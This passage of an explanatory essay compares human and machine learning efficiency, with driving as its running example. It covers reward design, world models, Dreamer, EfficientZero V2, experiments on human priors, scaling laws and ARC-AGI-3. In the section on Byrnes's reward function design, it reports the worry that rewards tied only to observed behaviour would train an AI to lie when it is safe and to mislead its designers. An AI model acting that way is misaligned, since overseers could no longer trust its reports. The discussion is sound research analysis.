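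There are good reasons to side with them about driving. Fright warns a driver that the car is skidding but doesn't show which way to turn the wheel. Dogs also startle, lose their balance and avoid large approaching objects, and nobody expects one to drive after 20 hours. Engineers can write similar signals for a simulated car, for instance by penalising hard braking or closeness to the kerb, so a shortage of such signals cannot be the whole difficulty. (Marblestone could reply that a few handwritten penalties are a poor substitute for thousands that evolution has refined.)

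The mechanism also depends on generalization, the ability that Sutskever says machines lack. When Patel asked how a warning about an unseen spider could frighten anyone who had never been trained on such warnings, Marblestone answered that the Learning Subsystem is a powerful algorithm that can generalize. A flinch predictor is limited by the concepts it receives. If the cortex represented each kerb as something entirely new, the fright from one would not help with the next.

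Marblestone conceded to Patel that language models have learned language without the social signals, such as eye contact, that seem to guide a baby. Whether a learner needs those signals apparently depends on where it starts. His account explains people's early sense that something is going wrong more convincingly than it explains how quickly they then acquire the skill.

### Why the wrong rewards might produce an indifferent agent

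Byrnes studies rewards mainly for AI alignment. He expects that someone will eventually build AI that works like the brain, learning by reinforcement and planning with a learned model of the world. In a 2026 interview, published by the podcast host Liron Shapira as *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he said he wants to know which reward functions, if any, would produce an agent that people would want to live with. He calls for a research field on this question, reward function design, and regards human social instincts as its best existing example.

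He worries about rewards that depend only on what an outside observer can see, which he says includes nearly all those in use. Suppose developers penalise an agent whenever they catch it lying. The penalties fit both a rule against lying and a rule against getting caught, but the agent is also rewarded whenever a lie succeeds, which fits only the second rule. With enough training, the agent should learn to lie when it is safe to do so. Even if it isn't hostile to anyone, such an agent has no reason to care about people's welfare for its own sake, because their welfare affects its reward only when it shows up in the score.

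Byrnes contrasts this with his own behaviour. In a thought experiment from *Reward Function Design*, an all-powerful being offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of peaceful aliens, so far away that no one would ever know. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. His reward depends on what he believes is happening, through the same kind of learned predictor that responds to a hidden spider. An agent whose reward depends only on visible behaviour would not find the thought unpleasant.

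If one reward trains a whole system to invent a better solar panel, the part that chooses its words may learn to mislead its designers whenever that helps the project. As a partial remedy, suggested by the birdsong argument, Byrnes would give that part a separate reward for clear and honest communication. He offers this as a research direction and has no complete reward function to propose. Copying human instincts would carry its own risks, because people's wish to impress others also leads them to deceive. Byrnes directs the argument at systems that get nearly all their competence from reinforcement learning, whereas language models get much of their behaviour from human writing.

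Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think human values need far less inherited machinery. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), they agree with Byrnes that the genome cannot point directly at learned concepts, but they argue that simple rewards are enough, because each reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it. A baby that tastes juice finds the sweetness rewarding and becomes more inclined to reach for juice in similar situations. Turner and Pope call such a learned inclination a shard, and they think adult values consist of many shards built up over years of experience.

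Turner and Pope disagree with Byrnes partly about whether such values would last. Byrnes's argument about the spider implies that people would slowly stop caring about absent friends if nothing renewed the reward. Turner and Pope can answer that people protect the values they already have, and one of Byrnes's examples supports this. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, although they know it would be rewarding, because they don't want to start craving it. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. In these cases the value function prevails over the reward function.

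This defence works only when people can see the threat coming. People know about addiction, but someone who breaks small promises to absent friends and gets away with it each time may never feel that their values are at stake. Byrnes describes an AI in training going wrong just as gradually, starting with infractions so minor that it could plausibly deny them. If Turner and Pope are right, developers might produce decent values with simple rewards and well-chosen early experience. On Byrnes's view, those values would wear away unless the reward function kept renewing them, so developers would first have to work out how the human reward function does this.

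## The view that people plan with a learned model of the world

Inherited reactions let a driver learn from near misses, but the driver feels nothing until the car comes close to the kerb. According to LeCun, a driver with a good world model doesn't need the near miss, because they can foresee that the car will leave the road if it keeps going straight, and can turn the wheel in time. LeCun's imaginary machine has no such model, so it has to drive off the cliff to learn what happens.

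The driver must foresee that the car could end up in a ditch and also know that this would be bad. In LeCun's design, a separate part judges whether outcomes are bad.

### LeCun's planner

LeCun set out the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep its total cost low. For a driver approaching a bend, it would work roughly like this:

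1. A perception module estimates the present state, such as the car's speed and the shape of the road.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions, for instance holding the wheel straight for the next two seconds.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, ending with the car in the ditch.
4. The intrinsic cost measures how bad each predicted state is in itself. The designers fix this module in advance, and learning cannot change it.
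5. The critic forecasts the intrinsic cost still to come after the prediction ends. It does learn, from a memory of earlier states and the costs that followed them.
6. The actor adjusts its proposal until the total predicted cost is as low as possible, carries out the first action, and starts again from the new state.

The intrinsic cost is a reward function and the critic is a value function, both with the sign reversed. The search in step 6 sets the design apart. The driver in the kerb example learned from a fall in value after the car had left the centre of its lane, whereas LeCun's actor compares predicted outcomes before it steers. For continuous actions such as steering, it can also work out which way to turn by calculating how a small change in the action would change the cost, but the driver's fright doesn't provide that direction.

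A world model would also help with self-evaluation, because it can distinguish the driver's mistakes from the dangers of the road, which a value function alone cannot do. After a skid on an icy bend, the driver can use the model to work out what would have happened with different steering. If a gentler turn would have prevented the skid, the driver made a mistake, but if the car would have skidded however the driver steered, the road was to blame. The accuracy of this judgment depends on how well the driver understands ice.

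Step 4 poses a problem because the intrinsic cost is fixed, but the predictions it has to evaluate are in a code that the machine learns for itself. No designer can know beforehand which part of that code will stand for a ditch. To solve the same problem, Byrnes proposed a set of predictors that learn from inborn reactions. LeCun's critic could play a similar role, but only after some bad outcomes have trained it.

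LeCun's group has made more progress with the world model than with the critic. Its work builds on an approach called JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of what comes next and discards detail that doesn't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves beside the road. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using the model could move objects it had never seen, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. The robot searched for movements whose predicted outcome would resemble a picture of the goal. People supplied that picture, so the experiment supports LeCun's ideas about prediction and search but does not test whether a machine can judge its own performance.

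LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which aims to build world models that predict the effects of actions in many settings, eventually including office work. According to Transformer, simulating actions before taking them has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks.

### How Dreamer practises in imagination

Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, has a working critic as well as a world model. It uses the model mainly for practice:

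1. From recorded experience, a network learns to compress each image into a short code, and to predict the next code and the reward from the present code and an action.
2. Starting from a recorded situation, the agent imagines what would follow. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again.
3. The critic learns from the rewards and values along these imagined sequences.
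4. The policy becomes more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic forecast, and less likely to choose those that turned out worse.

In most versions, the agent then plays for a while with its improved policy, adds the new experience to its records, and repeats the process.

In step 3, the critic's target for a state s is

R(s) = r + γ[(1 − λ)V(s′) + λR(s′)]

Here r is the predicted reward and s′ is the next imagined state. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the rest of the imagined sequence, R(s′), and how much on the critic's existing forecast, V(s′). At the end of the sequence, the target uses the critic's forecast to estimate all later rewards.

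In the earlier example, the untrained driver gives every state a value of 0.5. Here, γ is 1 and λ is 0.9, the driver imagines the car drifting into the kerb, and each value moves halfway to its target.

| State | Old value | Target | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the kerb | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drifting | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Centred | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.298 |

One imagined crash lowers all three values. Under this formula, a real crash would have lowered them in the same way, but it would also have wrecked a car. The value of being centred in the lane falls too far, because most drivers in that position arrive safely. Imagined trips that stay in the lane will raise it again.

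All this assumes that the model predicts the crash. Dreamer learns to predict events and rewards from records. If nothing in those records resembles a crash, it may predict passing straight through the kerb unharmed. Imagined practice can help a learner get more out of a few accidents, but the learner first needs some experience of accidents, such as falling off a bicycle in childhood.

### Diamonds without practice

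Minecraft is a computer game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. The third version of Dreamer was the first program to find one from scratch without human examples, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It needed about 1,400 hours of play, and its controls for making tools were simplified.

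*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recordings made by paid players and did not play at all while learning. The world model first learned to predict these recordings. The policy then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, while another part of the network learned to predict when a task was complete. Finally, the policy practised in imagined play generated by the world model, which stayed fixed.

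The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron one in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. No earlier agent had found diamonds by learning from recordings alone. Another agent, built on Gemma 3, a general model for images and text, learned from the same recordings and made the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Compared with imitation, imagined practice helped most with the hardest items, and it also made the agent faster.

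This is impressive control of a difficult game, but the agent learned less efficiently than a person does. The recordings it learned from amount to more than a hundred times the teenager's 20 hours and show people who already knew how to play. During the tests, the researchers also gave the agent its subtasks in order, so it did not have to work out that diamonds require an iron pickaxe.

A second experiment is more relevant to learner drivers. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but withheld most of the record of the players' key presses. They scored its predictions on a scale from 0 per cent, for a model trained without key presses, to 100 per cent, for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of key presses, the model scored 85 per cent on one measure of image accuracy and 100 per cent on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53 and 75 per cent.

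They also withheld from the model every key press made in two regions of the game that look nothing like the rest. The model had seen these regions only on video, yet it predicted the effects of actions there with scores of 76 and 80 per cent. Teenagers learning to drive may be in a similar position, since they have watched traffic from the passenger seat for years and may need only a few hours at the wheel to learn the effects of their own actions. The experiment measured only prediction, though. The agent that found the diamonds had learned from all the key presses, and nobody showed that 100 hours of them would have been enough to learn that skill.

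### Two hours of Atari

A standard test of sample efficiency, Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 actions, or about 1.85 hours of play, in each of 26 old video games. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an agent with an average score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), an earlier version needed 500 times fewer frames than DQN, a well-known Atari program from the 2010s.

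Like LeCun's actor, EfficientZero V2 looks ahead before it moves. It samples several actions, predicts the state and reward each would produce, and looks further ahead along the most promising ones, using the critic's forecast at the end of each branch. The policy then learns to choose the actions selected by the search, and the critic learns from the average of the values the search found. The agent also searches old stretches of play again with its current model, so it can learn better from experience it gathered when it was still playing badly.

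Two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about two-fifths of the agent's average. In both, it scored more than 12 times the human score. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games and fell short in the other 11, badly in some. The table compares it with BBF, an agent that does not plan, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues, 2023).

| Game | Human | EfficientZero V2 | BBF |
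|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 370.6 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 1,887 | 6,615 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 1,233 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 99.8 | 40.5 |
| Mean, all 26 games (human = 1) | 1 | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| Median, all 26 games (human = 1) | 1 | 1.29 | 0.92 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side, which EfficientZero V2 never did. If an agent has not yet seen a reward, its model predicts none, so searching through those predictions gives it no basis for choosing one action over another. Private Eye, where a detective hunts for scattered clues, is a harder case of the same problem. A person would guess that a chicken at the edge of a road should cross it, but the agent lacks the knowledge behind that guess.

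BBF complicates the case for planning because it comes close to EfficientZero V2 on average without planning. Its main innovation was to make the networks that estimate value much larger, but it also trains those networks to predict compressed descriptions of future states. So prediction may help a learner understand what it sees even if the learner never uses it to look ahead. If so, an agent's success would be weak evidence that it plans.

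EfficientZero V2 still held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), and may hold it now. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) raised BBF's score from 0.84 to 0.96 by averaging the value estimates of five networks, which took about eight times the computation. These scores average only the middle half of the results, and the paper does not compare its agent with EfficientZero V2.

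The best argument for world models may be that they help an agent learn many skills. Atari offers little evidence for this because the agent learns each game separately. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) describes a successor to EfficientZero that learns to control a simulated humanoid. A value function for walking is useless for opening a door, but the same physics governs both tasks, so experience of either improves a shared model. The paper claims the best results to date on a standard set of humanoid tasks. If people's world models work this way, a teenager's years of walking and cycling improve the model they later use to drive.

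### When the model is wrong

A learner that practises in imagination also picks up the errors in its model of the world, and these build up with each predicted step. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, a sequence of 15 steps has an 86 per cent chance of avoiding such an error, but a sequence of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that even the 15 steps used in the third version of Dreamer may be too many. They also derive an upper bound on the error in their own critic's targets that grows with the error in the model. Early in training, and for recent experience, their critic therefore learns from rewards the agent actually received.

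The model's errors are worse than random noise, because a policy trained inside the model learns to exploit any error that raises its predicted reward. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a car can clip a kerb at speed without harm. The policy may learn to cut corners. The critic learns from the same simulated trips, so it will predict a safe arrival, and the driver would feel confident until the car crashed.

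Hafner and colleagues took several precautions against this. Half of their training sequences showed a player completing a task, and they left these out when training the world model because it would otherwise have predicted success too often. They also penalised the policy for straying far from what human players did. The world model stayed fixed during imagined practice, so the policy could not improve its apparent results by changing the predictions. Byrnes argued for the same separation in his example of the camper and the spider.

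A successful agent mostly needs a world model that is accurate in the situations its own play leads to, and such a model may be inaccurate for a learner who behaves differently. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes a direct test, which is to freeze a trained agent's world model, train a new policy entirely inside it, and see how well that policy plays the real game. A teenager who has learned about traffic as a passenger faces a similar test on the first day of driving.

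### Should imagined practice count?

The same experiments show how much computation imagined practice can take. Training the third Dreamer on a single Atari game took 4 to 4.5 hours on one graphics card, using less than two hours of real play. DIAMOND, an agent whose model predicts the picture in much finer detail, took about six days per game.

Byrnes thinks this imagined practice should count when anyone compares machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing some 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it had needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million games as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that people have no spare time for so much rehearsal, because imagined experience replaces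 real experience. Someone playing chess in their head, for example, pays little attention to the room.

One reply is that most human simulation might be unconscious and run far faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible, but a count of lessons or miles probably can't show whether it is true.

He accepts that the tricks matter to engineers who have plenty of computing power and little data, and LeCun's comparison still holds on that question. A machine can drive over an imagined cliff 10,000 times without harm. As an explanation of how teenagers learn, however, Dreamer's method looks doubtful, since few of them mentally rehearse thousands of bends between lessons. Looking ahead is easier to believe in, because a driver could plausibly foresee a few ways of taking the next bend. EfficientZero V2 considers only 32 imagined states for each decision in its control tasks, while TD-MPC2,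 a planning agent with similar scores, considers 9,216. But the figure of 32 excludes the great deal of repeated training that EfficientZero V2 needed to acquire a useful model and critic.

Even the amount of real experience depends on when researchers start counting. *Reason to Play* (2026) compares EfficientZero V2 with people who are learning new games. The program first played simplified warm-up levels so that its world model could learn the basic rules, and the main comparison doesn't count those levels. That seems fair, since the people brought a lifetime of earlier experience, but it makes any single ratio between human and machine experience hard to interpret.

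### Sutton's case for learning that never stops

Learned models are still unreliable even for games, which are simpler than the real world. A person who tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers less than ten seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes turn into other objects. Self-driving companies also train their systems in learned simulators, yet still use far more driving than any teenager needs to learn. Byrnes, who thinks the brain does plan with a learned model, points out that nobody can yet take a general learning program, give it the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours.

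Richard Sutton thinks part of the trouble is that engineers try to finish the learning before the agent starts work. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, and they explain its aims in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is an approximation that an agent has to keep correcting from its own experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

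This argument is compatible with using world models. In 1991 Sutton himself published Dyna, a program that learned from both real and simulated steps, and Dreamer descends from that idea. The dispute is over when the model can stop changing. Dreamer 4 learned everything from a fixed set of recordings, without testing its predictions in the real game. That is an advantage for a robot that might hurt someone while it is still clumsy, but it would be a handicap for a learner driver. A model built up in the passenger seat will be wrong about how sharply this particular car brakes, and the driver can correct it at the first junction. Hafner and colleagues seem to accept some of this, since their suggestions for future work include small amounts of corrective practice in the real game.

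Neural networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in 2024. It repeatedly resets a few of a network's least useful units, and in their experiments it kept networks able to learn new tasks. Retaining old skills is a different problem, so his claim that forgetting is curable still needs to be demonstrated.

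Such an agent must also train and work on the same power supply. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning while using 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. Dreamer 4 can run on a single graphics chip once trained, but training it took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI processors.

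## The view that people have a head start, and experiments that test it

Byrnes wants to count a machine's imagined practice as practice. The LessWrong essay is similarly strict about people, arguing that their first sixteen years should count too. On this view, nobody learns to drive in just 20 or 30 hours. Teenagers spend those hours adapting a brain that evolution and childhood have already prepared, while the program in the comparison often starts as a network of random numbers and has to learn even that the world contains objects.

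### What a learner brings to the first lesson

A sixteen-year-old learning to drive can already judge distances, guess where a moving object will be in two seconds, and tell from a pedestrian's posture that she is about to step off the pavement. Roads and cars also help, because engineers have spent more than a century fitting signs, lane markings and pedals to human eyes and limbs.

The essay makes the same case about language. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But the child has also had twelve years of visual experience. The essay estimates that one eye sends about ten million bits a second, adds a fifth for the other eye because it sees mostly the same scene, and gets a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over twelve years. That is about 15 times the information in 40 trillion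 tokens. When someone points at a striped horse and says "zebra", the child already knows what an animal is and only has to learn the name.

Trained language models can be quick in the same way. A good one can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example, which the same network could not do before training, when its values were random.

Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, calculate how much such a head start can save. They imagine a farmer who wants to know how well two fertilisers work but can run only one trial. If he knows that both work by supplying nitrogen, he expects their effects to be similar, so he can apply them together and learn about both. Suppose the two effects have a correlation of 0.9, and chance variation in the harvest is as large as his uncertainty about either fertiliser. The paper's formula then implies that one trial removes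 62 per cent of his uncertainty, measured as variance, compared with 25 per cent if he believes the effects are unrelated.

Both farmers learn by the same rule, Bayes' theorem, so the whole difference comes from what they knew beforehand. A driver who understands grip is like the first farmer, because one slide on wet leaves also tells them something about gravel and ice. Davies and Sankar prove that this advantage disappears as the number of observations grows without limit. That would explain how a machine without the concept of grip could eventually drive well, after many more miles. The proof shows only that prior knowledge could produce a large gap in learning speed, and experiments are needed to measure how much of the actual gap it produces.

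### Taking the cues away

One way to test whether people have a head start is to make their prior knowledge useless and measure how much slower they become. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, fetches a key and takes it to a door, avoiding spikes and an enemy. They made versions that looked different but had the same layout and goal. Each version had 120 players, who were told only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

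| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look attractive, and useful things dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
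| Plain blocks, hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

Reversing the arrow keys raised the average to about 3 minutes, as did turning the picture on its side so that things fell sideways.

Broad assumptions mattered more than particular facts. Knowing that keys open doors helped players. Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players reached it before the door once both were plain blocks. Performance fell further when players could no longer tell which things were worth investigating, or assume that things that look alike behave alike. Babies acquire these assumptions early. Dubey and colleagues cite research finding that infants have a basic notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but cannot tell a step they can walk down from a cliff until about 18 months.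 So LeCun's teenager, who can learn to drive without going off a cliff to see what happens, probably learned about cliffs as a toddler.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave a reinforcement learning agent similar versions of a smaller game. The agent had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, and it did equally well when the researchers disguised them. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things looked different. Its network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole screen, which builds in the assumption that things that look alike are alike. The agent's design therefore included some prior knowledge, even though such agents supposedly start from nothing.

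Removing the visual cues made people about eleven times slower, but the gap between people and machines is much larger. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the usual pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The agent needed about 4 million with either, about 600 times as many as people needed with the unfamiliar pictures.

This remaining advantage could come from a better method of learning or from the considerable knowledge these players still had, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves you left, and that games have a goal. Dubey and colleagues built one further version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and could barely finish it themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The 20-minute average may also be too low, because many players gave up on the version it was measured on and the researchers had to raise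 the pay from $1 to $2.25. No experiment can remove all of an adult's prior knowledge, so this method can give a minimum for the value of that knowledge but cannot show how much of the advantage would remain without it.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people about how well they are doing. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They presumably thought they had done well, but they had missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

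### Building the knowledge in

The opposite experiment gives a machine human-like assumptions and measures how much faster it learns. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) did this with a program called EMPA. The program receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and it assumes that a short set of rules governs them. Under these rules, objects may stay still, drift, wander, chase or flee. They affect each other only on contact, for instance when one pushes, destroys or picks up another. A game ends when the number of objects of some kind falls to zero.

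EMPA still has to discover which rules apply. With ten kinds of object, its rule language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. The program judges each possible game, θ, by Bayes' theorem:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ)

The last term, p(θ), is the same for every game that EMPA's language can describe, so EMPA does not favour any of them in advance. Its head start comes entirely from not having to consider the games that the language cannot describe.

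To explore, EMPA makes plans to bring together kinds of object that it has never seen touch. A single contact usually settles what the two do to each other, because it assumes that objects of the same kind always behave alike. It then simulates possible moves with the rules it thinks most likely, and gives each imagined situation a score:

V = R(goal) + R(subgoal) + R(progress towards it)

This score serves as a critic, but EMPA does not have to learn it from past rewards. Once the program infers that a key opens the exit, it can calculate that moving closer to the key is an improvement, even if it has never won. A learner driver who understands what steering does could recognise a better line through a bend in the same way. This is the clearest case so far of a machine judging its own progress early on, and it does so by understanding the task.

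Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. They drew every object as a plain block in a random colour, so that nobody could recognise a key or a monster. Their measure of learning efficiency is

κ = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ actions taken)

EMPA scored higher than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA learned this after a few deaths.

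So a machine can learn some new tasks as fast as people do without relying on any undiscovered principle. But knowledge alone was not enough. When the researchers kept EMPA's rule language but made it explore at random, it failed about as many games as DDQN did. Planning also failed in many games when they removed the scores for subgoals and progress. EMPA needed both the right assumptions and a method that used them, which makes it harder to attribute human speed to only one of the two.

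The games also suited EMPA unusually well. Their designers had written them in the language EMPA uses to describe its guesses, so the correct answer was always among its options. EMPA also received a list of objects, so it did not have to interpret images. No comparable language exists for real scenes such as a wet road at dusk. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in settings that fit the program's assumptions less closely. They also leave open where people's assumptions come from and whether a machine could acquire similar ones from experience.

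### Would a larger network need less data?

The LessWrong essay suggests that size is another part of the head start. A human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If a synapse corresponds to one parameter, an adjustable number in an artificial network, the brain is about 15 times as large as the rumoured size of one of the biggest language models. Larger models need less data to reach the same level of performance, and a formula known as the Chinchilla law makes it possible to estimate how much less:

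L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. E is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have with unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the law from more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

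L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

With that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent.

If the model were infinitely large, the second term would vanish. The third could then grow to 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 0.1567 without making the total any worse. The amount of data could therefore shrink by a factor of

(0.1567 ÷ 0.0752)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.4

An infinitely large model would still need about 188 billion tokens, and one with 150 trillion parameters would need about 208 billion, 6.7 times fewer than the original. If the infinite model had only a child's 100 million words, counted as one token each, its loss would be about 4.3, and it would typically give the correct next token a probability of just over 1 per cent. According to this law, size alone cannot make up for having a thousand or more times less data.

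Size matters much more when the model is small. The same constants imply that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach a loss of 1.974, however much data it was trained on. One with 20 billion could, but it would need about 16 trillion tokens, 86 times as many as the infinite model. The essay's argument is therefore stronger for self-driving cars, whose programs must fit in an onboard computer's limited memory, than for large language models.

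These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The law was fitted to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, so even the 70-billion-parameter example lies outside that range. Besiroglu and colleagues also had to reconstruct 240 of the results from a published graph. They left out five runs that the law fitted badly. These runs used very few tokens for their model size, which makes them the most similar to a large brain with little data. Their losses were unusually high, so they give no evidence that huge networks do better than the law predicts.

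Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the law is least accurate where size and data are most out of proportion, because it treats their effects as independent. They propose a version in which the two interact:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With the constants from their two main sets of models, an infinite model would need roughly 2 or 5 times less data. The original Chinchilla constants give a factor of 5.2. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the law's advice on how to divide a computing budget between size and data, but that is a much less demanding use of the law than extrapolating to an infinite model. The exact factor is uncertain, but it is below ten in all of these fits.

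They all describe artificial networks that learn from text by current methods. A brain might gain far more from its size than these networks do, but then it would learn differently from them, as Sutskever claims.

### Eighteen years of experience

Byrnes accepts that a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons are not comparable to Waymo's mileage, because the teenager has already lived for years. His challenge therefore allows the machine 18 years of games, videos and books before its 30 hours of driving. He says that if any known algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person this way, someone would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He concludes that the brain can do things that no existing algorithm can, even with the same experience.

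The essay's author agrees that a few ideas are missing, especially about how to train a world model that can keep learning and apply its knowledge in new places, but he expects them to resemble existing methods. He also disputes that Byrnes's procedure would be the easier approach, because the resulting network might be too large for a car and would need more computing power. If so, the absence of such cars is weaker evidence than Byrnes thinks.

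The author also guesses that there is a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the game-playing agent that plans ahead, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. If that means driving day and night, it would take some 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's driving time but only an eighth of the teenager's life so far. The machine could be called the faster learner if childhood counts as training, but it would still be very slow compared with an experienced mind picking up a new skill.

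Byrnes has the stronger case for now. He claims only that no present algorithm can do this, and his critics would need a demonstration to refute him but have offered only an estimate. Still, the lack of any such machine does not show that known methods would fail, since companies had good commercial reasons to choose other approaches.

Byrnes's second objection is to the essay's figures for eyesight. He recalls, but says he did not check, that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except in tasks that directly need the missing sense. If people learned so well because of the amount of sensory data they receive, blind and deafblind people should be at a severe disadvantage. He adds that anyone who counts what a child sees should also count the images that models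 train on.

This is a good reason to distrust the comparison in bits, but a weaker reason to doubt the broader idea of a head start. A deafblind child still learns through touch and movement that objects are solid, that they fall, and that other people have intentions. These assumptions are the same as, or similar to, the ones Dubey and colleagues found most useful. A child may need little data to learn them, or may inherit some of them.

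### Games that nobody has played before

Byrnes's experiment is impractical, but researchers can at least test people and machines on tasks that are new to both. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games made for this purpose. On each turn, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful behaviour, similar to those built into EMPA. *Schema* (2026), which tests a program on the games, counts 25 that are public and 110 that are not.

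Nobody tells the player the goal. To play well, the player has to decide what would count as progress and judge each move against it, so the games test self-evaluation as well as learning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing for the first time. If people need 20 actions to finish a level and a program needs 40, its score for that level is (20 ÷ 40)², or 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only moves made in the game count as actions, so a program can imagine any number of moves without lowering its score. Byrnes would object to leaving out these imagined moves, for the same reason he objects to leaving out AlphaZero's practice games.

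People can solve all the games, most of them in a few minutes. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with one piece of connecting software and 99.9 per cent with another. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

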